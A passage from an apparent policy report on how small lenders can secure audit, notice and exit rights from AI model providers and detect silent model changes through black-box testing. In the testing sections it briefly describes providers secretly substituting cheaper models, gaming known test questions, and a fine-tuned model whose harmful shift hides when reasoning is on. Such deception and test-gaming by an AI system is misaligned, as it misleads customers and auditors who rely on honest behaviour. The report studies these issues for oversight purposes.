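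The paper also recommends that banking and fintech associations develop model clauses and common questionnaires, and pool legal and technical expertise. Twenty Kenyan lenders, for example, could then share the cost of having a lawyer study Anthropic's terms. An association could also collect its members' requests and compare the replies, which would show whether a provider had refused a clause or one lender had asked the wrong person.

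European law may give some African firms more bargaining power. Suppose a Nairobi fintech builds a credit-scoring system on a US model and sells it to a German bank. The EU's AI Act generally treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so the bank may ask for test results, help with incidents and notice of changes. But the fintech can't promise notice of model updates if the US supplier gives none.

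The fintech could cite Article 25 of the Act to the US model maker. The article requires the provider of a high-risk system and certain suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance needed for compliance. The EU has revised some of the Act's deadlines, so the fintech would have to check when this requirement applies. A lender that uses the same model only for Kenyan borrowers could not normally make this argument, because neither its system nor the results go to Europe.

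### Whether strict rules help small markets

Supporters of strict rules count on banks' combined bargaining power, as European regulators do. If no Ghanaian bank may sign a contract without an audit right, a provider that refuses to grant one has to give up the country's whole banking market.

Opponents reply that a provider may do that, leaving the banks to break the rule or go without the model, which has its own risks. In Business Standard's *Making outsourcing work* (2026), Swaminathan J, who became a deputy governor of the RBI in 2023, points out that specialised suppliers can offer better safeguards than a small institution could afford. He also insists that a contract cannot relieve a bank of its duties to customers and regulators, so he is unlikely to accept a missing audit right in exchange for good technology.

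The disagreement depends largely on what it costs the provider to say yes. A provider that cares only about profit will accept a country's clauses if

n × (m − v) > F

where n is the number of banks that would buy, m the yearly profit from each, v the yearly cost of honouring the clauses for each bank, and F the yearly cost of dealing with that country's rules at all, such as local lawyers and preparation for inspections.

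Suppose m is $30,000, v is $5,000 and F is $200,000. The provider needs more than eight banks to make the effort worthwhile, so it would accept the rules of a country with 40 interested banks and leave one with five. If the small country copied clauses that the provider had already written for European banks, F might fall to $20,000, and a single bank would be enough. (These figures are invented.)

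This suggests that a small country should stay close to the wording used in a large market and be careful about local additions. India can probably require a six-hour incident deadline and a veto over subcontractors without losing providers. A country with five banks would take a bigger risk by requiring either, and should do so only if it is prepared to lose the provider. However, DORA's contract clauses do not specifically mention model updates, so a country that copied them would have the same gap.

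A bank can cite a strict rule to refuse a contract that lacks a required clause, but this argument carries little weight if the provider thinks the supervisor will overlook the omission. Supervisors with few staff are most likely to have this problem. A bank can also weaken the rule by describing a hosted model as subscribed software or a material service as minor. Both the bank and the provider gain from such descriptions, so the supervisor has to check them for the rule to work.

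As a compromise, small countries could adopt India's comply-or-explain arrangement and extend it to domestic banks. A bank whose provider refused a clause would report the refusal and propose limits on how it uses the model. The supervisor could accept the limits for a fixed period and use the reports to track which providers refuse which clauses. It could then approach a provider on behalf of all the affected banks, or together with supervisors in neighbouring countries. Banks might start treating the exception as routine, so the supervisor would have to be willing to reject some explanations.

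## What surveys and supervisors' records say about rights in use

A bank can hold an audit right for years without sending an auditor. Interviews, surveys and supervisors' records give some idea of which rights customers obtain and how they use them. Most of this evidence concerns cloud services and large firms in Europe and the United States, so a small customer of an AI model will probably have less success obtaining and using such rights.

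### What cloud customers asked for

Customers were negotiating cloud contracts long before frontier models were available. *Negotiating cloud contracts* (Hon, Millard and Walden, 2012) was the first in-depth research on these negotiations. It draws on interviews with providers, customers and others in the market, and concentrates on cases in which a customer had asked to change the standard terms. The two sides argued most about the provider's liability, service levels, data protection and security, termination rights, the provider's freedom to change the service unilaterally, and intellectual property. Audit is not a separate item on this list, although a customer might raise it under security.

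A study of customers who asked for changes can't show how many others, such as a clinic that clicked "accept", never asked. The three researchers expected changes negotiated by large customers to spread to standard terms. Judging by Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms, this has happened only to a limited extent with AI models.

The US Treasury examined banks' use of the cloud in 2023, with help from many members of the American Bankers Association. The association's magazine, ABA Banking Journal (2023), lists insufficient transparency from cloud companies first among the six challenges the Treasury identified. This probably hurts small banks more than large ones, which can assign staff to keep asking for information. The banks were American, as are the largest cloud companies, so customers can struggle to see what their suppliers are doing even when those suppliers are not foreign.

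Banks and officials then worked together on a voluntary tool for drafting cloud contracts. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), it has 21 pages and 16 sections, on subjects including audits by banks and regulators, supply chains, data location, and notification. A small bank can use it as a checklist and save some legal fees.

### How much financial firms rely on outside AI

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed British financial firms about AI four times. In 2022, 58 percent of firms were using it. By 2024 the share had reached 75 percent, and a third of all uses came from outside suppliers, according to the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The Bank of England and FCA published the fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. The share had risen to 86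 percent, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, also reports from the fourth survey that outside AI is now part of more than half of high-materiality systems, which are roughly those that matter most to a firm. The earlier figure of a third covered all uses of AI, however trivial, so the two figures don't show that reliance on suppliers rose from a third to a half in two years.

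In 2024 the top three cloud providers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms reported, while the top three model providers accounted for only 44 percent of the model providers, according to *BoE/FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS. Firms therefore seemed to have more choice of model than of cloud, which should make a threat to leave a model maker more believable. That choice helps less if the rival model runs on the same cloud.

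The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) surveyed financial authorities as well as firms for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which gives some attention to emerging markets. The Inter-American Development Bank contributed a piece on how supervisors in Latin America use AI. If AI tools can read contracts reliably, a supervisor with few staff could use them to find missing clauses.

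### How often banks carry out audits

Since 2022 the European Central Bank has collected the outsourcing registers of the large banks it supervises. According to the ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024), 109 banks had 29,022 active contracts for critical functions at the end of 2022. The banks themselves judged that 3,507 of these, or 12 percent, did not comply with the European Banking Authority's guidelines. In the previous three years, they had assessed the risks of 79 percent of these non-compliant contracts but audited only 39 percent. Unlike a risk assessment, which a bank can do on its own, an audit requires the supplier's cooperation and people with the right skills.

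The ECB gives audit figures only for the non-compliant contracts, so the figures do not show how often banks audit the rest. Many of the 3,507 contracts may be with companies in the bank's own group, because outside providers held only about a third of all critical contracts. The ECB also warns that non-compliance may be higher than banks report.

The register does not show whether a supplier refused an audit or the bank never requested one. Most evidence on contract rights has this problem. A bank that has never tried to use a right has no refusal to report, so a clause can be worthless for years without anyone noticing.

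A year later, the non-compliant share had fallen to 9.9 percent, but contracts last audited more than three years earlier had become more common, according to the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025). One would expect this if banks were improving the text of their contracts faster than they were carrying out inspections.

The same registers contain banks' own estimates of how easily they could leave their providers. In the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), banks rated 82 percent of outsourced critical functions as difficult or impossible to move to another provider, up from 80 percent a year before. Nearly all of these would also be difficult or impossible to bring in-house. The "impossible" group shrank from 12.5 to 8.6 percent of spending, while the "difficult" group grew. That may be a real improvement, or banks may have become more careful about telling their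 supervisor that they could not leave.

These banks each spent about €57 million on cloud services on average. If they expect trouble leaving their providers, an exit clause alone is unlikely to enable a lender that spends $60,000 to leave.

### What incident reports show about notice and compensation

Under DORA, a financial firm must send its supervisor a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The time limit runs only from when the firm itself knows, so a supplier that is slow to report an incident cannot make the firm late, whereas it can under India's six-hour rule.

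The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives the first annual results. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025 and attributed 29 percent to a failure by a third party. Third parties include other financial firms and infrastructure operators as well as technology suppliers, and the published totals do not separate AI models from other technology.

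The count also overstates the number of separate failures, because every affected firm files its own report. On 27 February 2025, a storage fault stopped T2, the system that settles large payments between euro area banks, for about 10 hours. Two months later, a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. Both events produced a visible jump in reports. No contract with a software company would have prevented either event.

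Firms also had to report the cost of each incident and any money they recovered. Almost 40 percent of reports put the cost at zero, about 10 percent put it below €1,000 and another 15 percent left the field blank. The authorities suspect that some firms wrongly left out staff time. Firms recovered money in about 3 percent of incidents. Even if all of that money came from suppliers, suppliers would have paid in only about one in ten of the incidents that third parties caused. The true share could be higher, because the authorities could not use a third of the answers, including some that gave a date instead of an amount.

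This fits the earlier prediction that claims against suppliers are seldom worth bringing, but doesn't prove it, since many firms may have lost too little to bother claiming. A gradual fall in the quality of a model's answers might never enter the data, because the bank would have to notice it and then decide that it was serious enough to count as a major incident.

The authorities plan to analyse incident reports together with the registers of contracts, which would help them trace failures to particular critical suppliers. A supervisor in a small country could start more simply, by asking each bank which supplier failed, when the supplier told the bank, and what the supplier paid.

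### How a pooled audit works

The best-documented arrangement for sharing an inspection is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG), which began in June 2017. Girg and Bahnemann (2018) set out its rules in *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group*. Both worked for Deutsche Börse, the German exchange company that came up with the idea.

Any regulated financial institution may take part if it already buys from the cloud company, has an unrestricted audit right in its own contract, and can supply at least one auditor and one legal contact. An audit then goes through these steps:

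1. The group and the cloud company agree on a rough scope and timetable, and invite other institutions to join.
2. Each institution makes sure that its own contract grants an audit right, signs the group's collaboration agreement, and waits for the cloud company to confirm the right.
3. The cloud company waives its confidentiality terms so that the members can share what they learn.
4. The members agree on the most serious risks and write a detailed plan.
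5. They send the company a formal letter and a first request for documents.
6. Their auditors examine evidence remotely and visit offices and data centres.
7. The auditors write down their observations, the company checks the facts, and the group sends it a final report.
8. Each institution decides what the results mean for its own business and follows up on any problems, alone or with the group.

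The auditors inspect what the cloud company controls, such as its buildings, hardware, platform and staff access. Each customer still has to check its own settings and users. AWS says that in the 2024 round the auditors also looked at how it manages changes, suppliers and data portability. If a future round covered Bedrock, they could ask how AWS installs a new version of Claude, but they could not ask Anthropic why it had changed the model.

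Members of a pooled audit pay their own costs, including travel. BrightTALK's *Pooled audits*, a webcast with auditors from Germany's Commerzbank, also mentions a compensation structure that reflects the collective effort, so the others may compensate members that do more of the work.

The audits are slow. The 2022 audit of AWS lasted from February to December and included visits to Seattle, Dublin and Frankfurt. The 2020 audit of Google took about six months and was entirely remote because of the pandemic (Urbas, 2021, *Earning customer trust through a pandemic*). The group had 39 members in 2020 and more than 50 by 2022.

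Only the participants and their regulators may see the results of these rounds, so outsiders learn almost nothing about them. The public accounts come from the cloud companies and consist largely of compliments. In AWS's account of the 2022 round, the auditors thank its security team for "exercising constant pressure for the timely delivery of information". Apparently the team had to keep pushing its own colleagues at Amazon for answers, even though the auditors were acting for some of Europe's largest financial firms.

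### Whether small banks elsewhere could copy it

Girg and Bahnemann illustrate the savings with an audit that takes 100 units of effort. If two banks want similar audits, 80 units are common to both and 20 are particular to each. The cloud company's effort falls from 200 units to 120. When n banks split the common part equally, each bank's effort is

20 + 80/n

Suppose 100 units cost a bank $200,000, an invented figure, and running the group costs nothing.

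| Banks in the pool | Share of the common work | Own work | Total for each bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| 5 | $32,000 | $40,000 | $72,000 |
| 20 | $8,000 | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| 50 | $3,200 | $40,000 | $43,200 |

Twenty Kenyan lenders would each save about three quarters of the cost. But the remaining $48,000 is still most of what the Nairobi lender in the earlier example pays for its model in a year, and adding another 30 lenders would barely reduce it. To cut the cost much further, the lenders would have to accept one common scope and give up most of their individual questions. That is easier for lenders that all use the same model to read payslips than for banks with very different businesses.

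They might also have to hire outside auditors, since few small lenders employ anyone who can inspect a data centre. CCAG decided against hiring one firm for the whole group, but other groups have worked with one. In January 2025 the Worshipful Company of Information Technologists, a City of London livery company, announced a pooled cloud audit with the accounting firm Grant Thornton on behalf of UK and global banks (WCIT, 2025).

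Permission to audit is a bigger obstacle than cost, because pooling makes an existing audit right affordable but does much less to help a customer obtain one. Every CCAG member must already have an audit right, and a Kenyan lender on Anthropic's standard terms has none. A provider that owes 20 customers an inspection each has good reason to prefer one joint visit, but a provider that can refuse all 20 saves nothing by agreeing to a pool.

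Financial institutions outside Europe may also be able to join European groups. The 2018 rules open CCAG to all regulated financial institutions, although the cloud companies describe its members as European. The European Cloud User Coalition (ECUC), a separate body that develops requirements for using public cloud services, accepts institutions from outside Europe if they have at least one European branch, according to its *Membership*. A large African bank could therefore apply only if it had a branch in Europe.

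The auditors might also not have inspected the data centres that a foreign member uses. According to AWS, the 2023 audit of the company focused on regions where members ran their systems, such as Frankfurt. The bank in Cape Town could rely on findings about company-wide controls, but it would need someone to inspect the South African data centres.

### What sellers disclose when buyers ask

Customers that cannot inspect a supplier have to rely on documents. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for companies that sell AI to US state and local governments. The GovAI Coalition, a group of such governments, created the form. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and scored 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025.

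Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks on this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. One vendor claimed 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing". A buyer can learn little from that figure without knowing which questions the vendor used in the test.

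The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms, so some vendors treated them as advertising. Others feared that competitors would use public-records laws to obtain their methods. Buyers did not always press vendors for more, and one finance specialist cared only whether the product solved the problem. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete and leave each government to judge the answers.

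Agencies often relied on SOC 2 reports or ISO certificates instead. These are more trustworthy than a vendor's self-assessment, but buyers have no comparable certificate for a model's behaviour, bias or fitness for a particular job.

Private questions may work better than a public form. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a vendor that did its best to answer because it felt safe in the relationship and did not think the questions were a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start such conversations and adding independent audits, trials or tests. Even a small buyer can send follow-up questions, though a vendor has more reason to spend time on them when it hopes for a large contract.

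Vendors could not answer some questions. Many had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and had no access to information about the training data or the model's internals. As with a reseller, an audit clause in the vendor's contract might not cover the company that made the model.

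## Experiments on whether a customer can check a model from outside

The 60-day notice clause in the Cape Town bank's imaginary contract gives the bank little protection if the provider can change the model unnoticed. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a silent update can lower an application's accuracy, make the model refuse requests it used to accept, or break the output format that other software depends on. The bank can't inspect the weights, so it has to infer such changes from the model's answers.

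To do this, the bank sends a fixed set of prompts on one date, sends them again with the same settings on a later date, and compares the answers. Some answers will differ even if nothing has changed, because a model's wording is partly random. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) cites a comparison of two OpenAI models in which answers from the same version disagreed 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7 percent in the other. The bank therefore has to check whether answers from different dates differ more than answers from the same date.

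### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token, a word or piece of a word. They then calculate

gap = A + B − 2C

where A is the average similarity between answers in the first set, B the average within the second set, and C the average between one set and the other. If the model hasn't changed, the gap should be close to zero. To find out how large a gap could arise by chance, they can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate it. At the 5 percent level, the test reports a change if the real gap is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones.

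The simulations used 25 prompts, with an average of 10 answers to each. The test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it typically caught about three in four of the changes. These changes were watermarking, which hides a signal in the text, and quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save money. The test was much less likely to detect the mildest form of quantisation.

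They then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test.

A failed test doesn't mean the answers were worse. On programming tasks, the gap was only moderately related to differences in accuracy. The Cape Town bank has no published copy of Claude to compare with, so it has to use Claude's earlier answers as the reference. The bank could notice a change since January, but not that it had received the wrong model in January.

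### When a provider substitutes a cheaper model

A provider that wants to save money may use a cheaper model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried the test from *Model Equality Testing* on such mixtures. When a quantised version produced a fifth of the answers, the test did no better than chance. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style also failed to tell quantised models from the originals, scoring around 50 percent. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

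An honest provider can also fail a test. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers usually don't document the settings they choose, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A customer that compares a service with one reference setup may mistake a difference in settings for a substituted model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how well one test, using 80 samples, distinguishes a substituted model from the same model with different settings. The test flagged 78 percent of real substitutions and only 8 percent of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61 percent of switches between low and high reasoning effort on the same model. Those are false alarms for an auditor looking for fraud, but they may be the most useful results for a bank, because a lower reasoning setting was one of the causes of Claude Code's decline in 2026.

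Some stronger tests need a genuine copy of the model to run alongside the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents one such test, which a customer can therefore use for Llama but not for Claude. A customer checking a reseller of a closed model can use the official service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three unofficial resellers with official services this way. At one of them, the supposed GPT-5 gave detectably different answers to mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test does not certify a faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

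### Cheap tests that run every hour

Gao's test is cheap to run once, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, put the cost of running it hourly at $146 a year for each model. The equivalent figure for their own method is 14 cents. They send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Even a slight change to the weights shifts these probabilities.

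They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months, though most for only part of that time. To limit false alarms, they counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models hosted by other companies. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is mildly reassuring for its customers.

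Only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic and Bedrock did not return them in March 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text. At a temperature of zero, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, and the model alternates between them. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and the customer then sees only one of the two.

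The customer finds such prompts by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. Checking five of them every hour costs about $2.20 a year at the 2025 prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. In laboratory tests on open models, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90 percent of the time. That is too unreliable for a single hourly result to justify a complaint, so in a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers looked for shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight, and a public changelog confirmed one.

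The researchers tested the method only on cheap endpoints, so its performance on the most expensive models is uncertain. It also failed on two Bedrock endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because they could not see the first token. Neither method identifies the cause of a change. When the researchers asked four companies about suspected changes in 2025, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

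### How many prompts reveal a fall in accuracy

The Nairobi lender in the earlier example mainly wants to know whether the model still reads payslips correctly. Suppose it gets 92 percent of them right, and the lender wants to notice if that falls to 88 percent. The number of prompts it needs on each date is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, so it misses one such fall in five. With p₁ = 0.92 and p₂ = 0.88,

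n = 7.84 × 0.1792 / 0.0016 ≈ 880

Smaller falls require far more prompts:

| Accuracy falls from 92 percent to | Prompts needed on each date |
|---|---|
| 82 percent | 170 |
| 88 percent | 880 |
| 90 percent | 3,200 |
| 91 percent | 12,200 |

The formula assumes different prompts on each date. The lender can do better by using the same payslips twice and counting only those on which the result changed. If the model's answers change from right to wrong on 6 percent of payslips and from wrong to right on 2 percent, about 390 payslips are enough. Six rewordings of one question do not count as six questions, because their answers tend to be right or wrong together.

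If each payslip, with its instructions, takes 1,500 tokens and each answer takes 200, 880 prompts cost about $6 at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used in 2025 ($3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens). The lender can reuse last month's answers as the reference, so testing costs about $6 a month if done monthly and $26 if done weekly. Even if a frontier model cost ten times as much, a monthly test would account for about $60 of a $5,000 monthly model bill.

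Marking the answers can cost more than producing them. A program can check a salary figure against the correct one at almost no cost. But if staff spent two minutes judging each answer, 880 answers would take about 29 hours.

A lender that tests every month at the 5 percent level has nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It could repeat any failed test on fresh payslips before complaining, or lower the false alarm rate to 1 percent and use about 1,300 prompts. It should also keep comparing new results with the first month's, because a model that lost one point a month might pass every month-to-month test.

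Faults that affect only some requests are harder to find. At its peak, one of Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. With 880 prompts, the lender would have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fault like that only if accuracy on the affected requests fell from 92 percent to about 67 percent.

In Kaplan's experiments, an overall score missed changes concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, so the lender should also score each task separately. He also trained a model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked normal when it reasoned before answering, but they had clearly shifted when he switched reasoning off. A customer should therefore test with the reasoning setting it uses, and test again if it changes that setting.

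### How far more data can replace access

A customer that can't see inside a model might try to compensate by asking it more questions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well this works. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large the auditor's own network was. They ran each combination 64 times.

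| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the difference in a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditor |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internals |
| Decide whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four open-weight language models | Access to one hidden layer, the internal numbers from one stage of processing |

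In the first task, more queries could largely replace access to the model's internals. With a reasonably large auditor, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the difference between groups runs from 0 to 1. Full access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the outputs already contain the averages the auditor is trying to compare.

In the second task, an auditor that saw only the model's final prediction did no better than a coin toss, however many queries it made.

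Lie detection fell in between. The researchers scored each auditor by how often it ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, while one with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, so 30 times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. The trade-off varied between models, and for one, Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers.

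These rates are not ready for use in a contract. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, and the auditors learned mostly from lies that the dataset's creators had instructed the models to tell. Even auditors with full access and the most data scored only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. The study can still help a customer decide what to ask for. A lender worried about unequal treatment of two groups could ask for free test queries, which a provider can grant without revealing secrets. Those queries would not help a lender that suspects the provider of faking its answers to auditors.

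### What a customer can find out with black-box access

Black-box access lets a customer send inputs and read outputs, but not see the weights or code. This is enough to answer many questions that matter in daily use, but not most questions about why the model behaves as it does.

| Question | Can black-box tests answer it? | What the customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Have the answers to our prompts changed? | Usually | Repeated samples with the same settings |
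| Has accuracy fallen by four points? | Yes | About 880 prompts with known answers |
| Do two groups of borrowers get different results? | Largely | Enough comparable cases from each group |
| Does a cheaper model answer a small share of our requests? | Rarely | The provider's routing records |
| Did new weights, a filter or new hardware cause the change? | No | The provider's logs |
| Is this the model described in the safety report? | No | A way to verify which version is running |
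| Who read or kept our prompts? | No | An inspection or an assurance report |

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine model providers and found that none let outsiders verify that the model answering a request was the one in the provider's published safety evaluation. The reply may name an exact version, but the customer has to trust the provider that the name is correct. Anthropic came closest, because it gives fixed versions their own names and named the version it had evaluated. A fixed version can still behave differently if Anthropic changes a filter around it.

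Providers could offer better proof. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check whether the deployment has changed. Cai and colleagues recommend secure hardware that can attest to which model it is running. In their trial with a small model, the hardware reduced tokens per second by less than 3 percent under heavy use. But the provider has to install this hardware and let customers check the results.

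### Whether a test would prove a breach

A test result would be useful evidence in a dispute, but how much it proves depends on the notice clause. If the clause requires notice before the provider changes the weights, a shift in the answers shows only that something changed. The provider could attribute the shift to new hardware, and the customer would need the provider's logs to rebut that. If the clause requires notice of any change that affects the answers, the customer could make most of its case from its own records.

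Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators require providers to re-evaluate a model after a large change in its abilities, update its documentation when its answers to a fixed set of prompts drift too far, and disclose changes to components such as filters and standing instructions. A bank could also put the last two duties in a contract.

A limit on the error rate is easier to enforce, because the customer doesn't have to prove the cause. The clause suggested earlier lets the bank leave if more than 5 percent of answers to agreed questions are wrong. On 880 questions, 5 percent is 44 errors, but chance could easily produce 48 in a given month. The bank would need about 56 errors to show, at the 5 percent significance level, that the true rate was above the limit. The contract should therefore state how many errors count as a breach, which settings to use and who marks the answers.

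The parties could also ask an independent tester to hold the questions, so that the provider can't prepare for them and the bank can't pick difficult ones afterwards. The tester would keep dated copies of every prompt and answer. Without such an agreement, a provider can object to almost every choice the bank made. Even strong evidence raises only the chance of winning, not the liability cap, so the test is more useful as a reason to leave without penalty than as support for a small damages claim.

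### Whether standard terms allow these tests

Anthropic's terms clearly allow a lender to measure accuracy on its own payslips. The risk of breaching the terms grows as a test moves from the customer's own work towards identifying the model. Anthropic's ban on reverse engineering, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also covers helping anyone else to reverse engineer, so hiring an outside tester would not get around it. A test that only detects a change doesn't reconstruct anything, but a provider might argue that a test designed to expose hidden settings does.

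Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, counting clauses that could extend to it. Cohere forbids benchmarking by name, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict customers from using their services to compete with them. These competition clauses pose little risk to a lender that never builds models, but more to an outside testing company that does. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

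Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking, which they suggest could require testers to have no commercial aim and to notify the provider. A lender testing a product it pays for might not meet the first condition, so a clause in its own contract would protect it better. The clause could allow the lender and its auditor to run automated tests, keep the results and show them to a regulator or arbitrator.

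Customers should also run the tests through the API. Anthropic's consumer terms generally bar automated access without an API key, so a clinic that runs a nightly script through an ordinary chat account could breach those terms.

### Tests in local languages

A provider is more likely to notice that a model has got worse in English than in Wolof. *Model Equality Testing* used prompts from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French and Russian, and none in an African language. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) evaluated several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. Every model did better in English than its average across the African languages, and results were particularly weak in Wolof and Yoruba.

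Newer models are generally better at languages with little training data. *M-GATE* (2026) found that average translation scores for these languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive releases, while those for widely used languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. An update may therefore help a customer in Nairobi more than one in London. But the study compared different models and did not follow one service over time, so it can't show whether some updates made a model worse at a particular language.

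An overall test can easily miss such a decline. If a tenth of the lender's prompts are in Swahili and accuracy on those falls by four points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. Detecting that would take about 74,000 prompts on each date. A separate Swahili test would need about 880 prompts on each date if accuracy fell from 92 percent to 88, or about 2,100 if it fell from 70 percent to 66.

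Counting refusals is an easier first check, because a program can usually do it without an answer key. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests models' knowledge of world events, found large drops in accuracy when the questions were in Amharic or Tok Pisin instead of English, largely because the models refused to answer more often. About 370 prompts are enough to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 2 to 6 percent.

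The lender can build its test from past cases that staff have checked, after removing names and account numbers. Questions translated from English would miss local abbreviations and the mix of Swahili and English that borrowers type. Several lenders could prepare the questions together, but each would still need to test its own instructions and settings.

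## What cloud regulation and migration data show about leaving a provider

A lender may decide to leave its provider if tests show that a model has got worse. There is little independent data on how hard it is to leave a hosted AI model, but competition authorities have studied why customers stay with their cloud providers. Many customers buy models through those providers, so the cloud data is a useful guide, although moving databases differs from moving prompts.

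### The UK cloud investigation

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition between cloud companies was not working well. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Microsoft and AWS each had 30 to 40 percent of the UK and EEA market for basic computing infrastructure, and Google came third with 5 to 10 percent. According to the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Summary of final decision* (2025), fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider each year.

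That figure alone doesn't prove customers are trapped, since customers also stay with suppliers they like. Jigsaw's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research Final Report*, based on interviews for the CMA, found that firms using a single cloud provider were mostly satisfied. But Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which would have been harder if customers could easily leave.

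Cloud companies charge egress fees for moving data out. The CMA's *Appendix M* estimates, for each of three years, that moving all its data out once would cost an average customer at most 5 percent of its annual cloud spending. The smallest customers would pay the largest share of their spending. Firms with very large amounts of data called the fees a real obstacle, but others hardly noticed them. One customer quoted in the CMA's *Appendix O* had never paid more than 0.5 percent of its monthly bill in egress fees, and considered time and effort the main burden of switching. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that customers found switching more complex and slower than expected.

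Microsoft's software licences are another obstacle to leaving. AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for products such as Windows Server than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. A ministry that depends on this software therefore has a reason to stay on Azure, and may buy its AI model there too.

The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 its board chose a softer approach for cloud services and welcomed voluntary steps by both companies. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for UK customers that switch. Microsoft had previously allowed 60 days and AWS 90. Both would charge no more than cost for data that customers move between clouds in everyday use.

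The law firm Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* describes these steps as non-binding, but both companies agreed to put the fee terms in their UK contracts, so a customer can enforce them even if the CMA can't.

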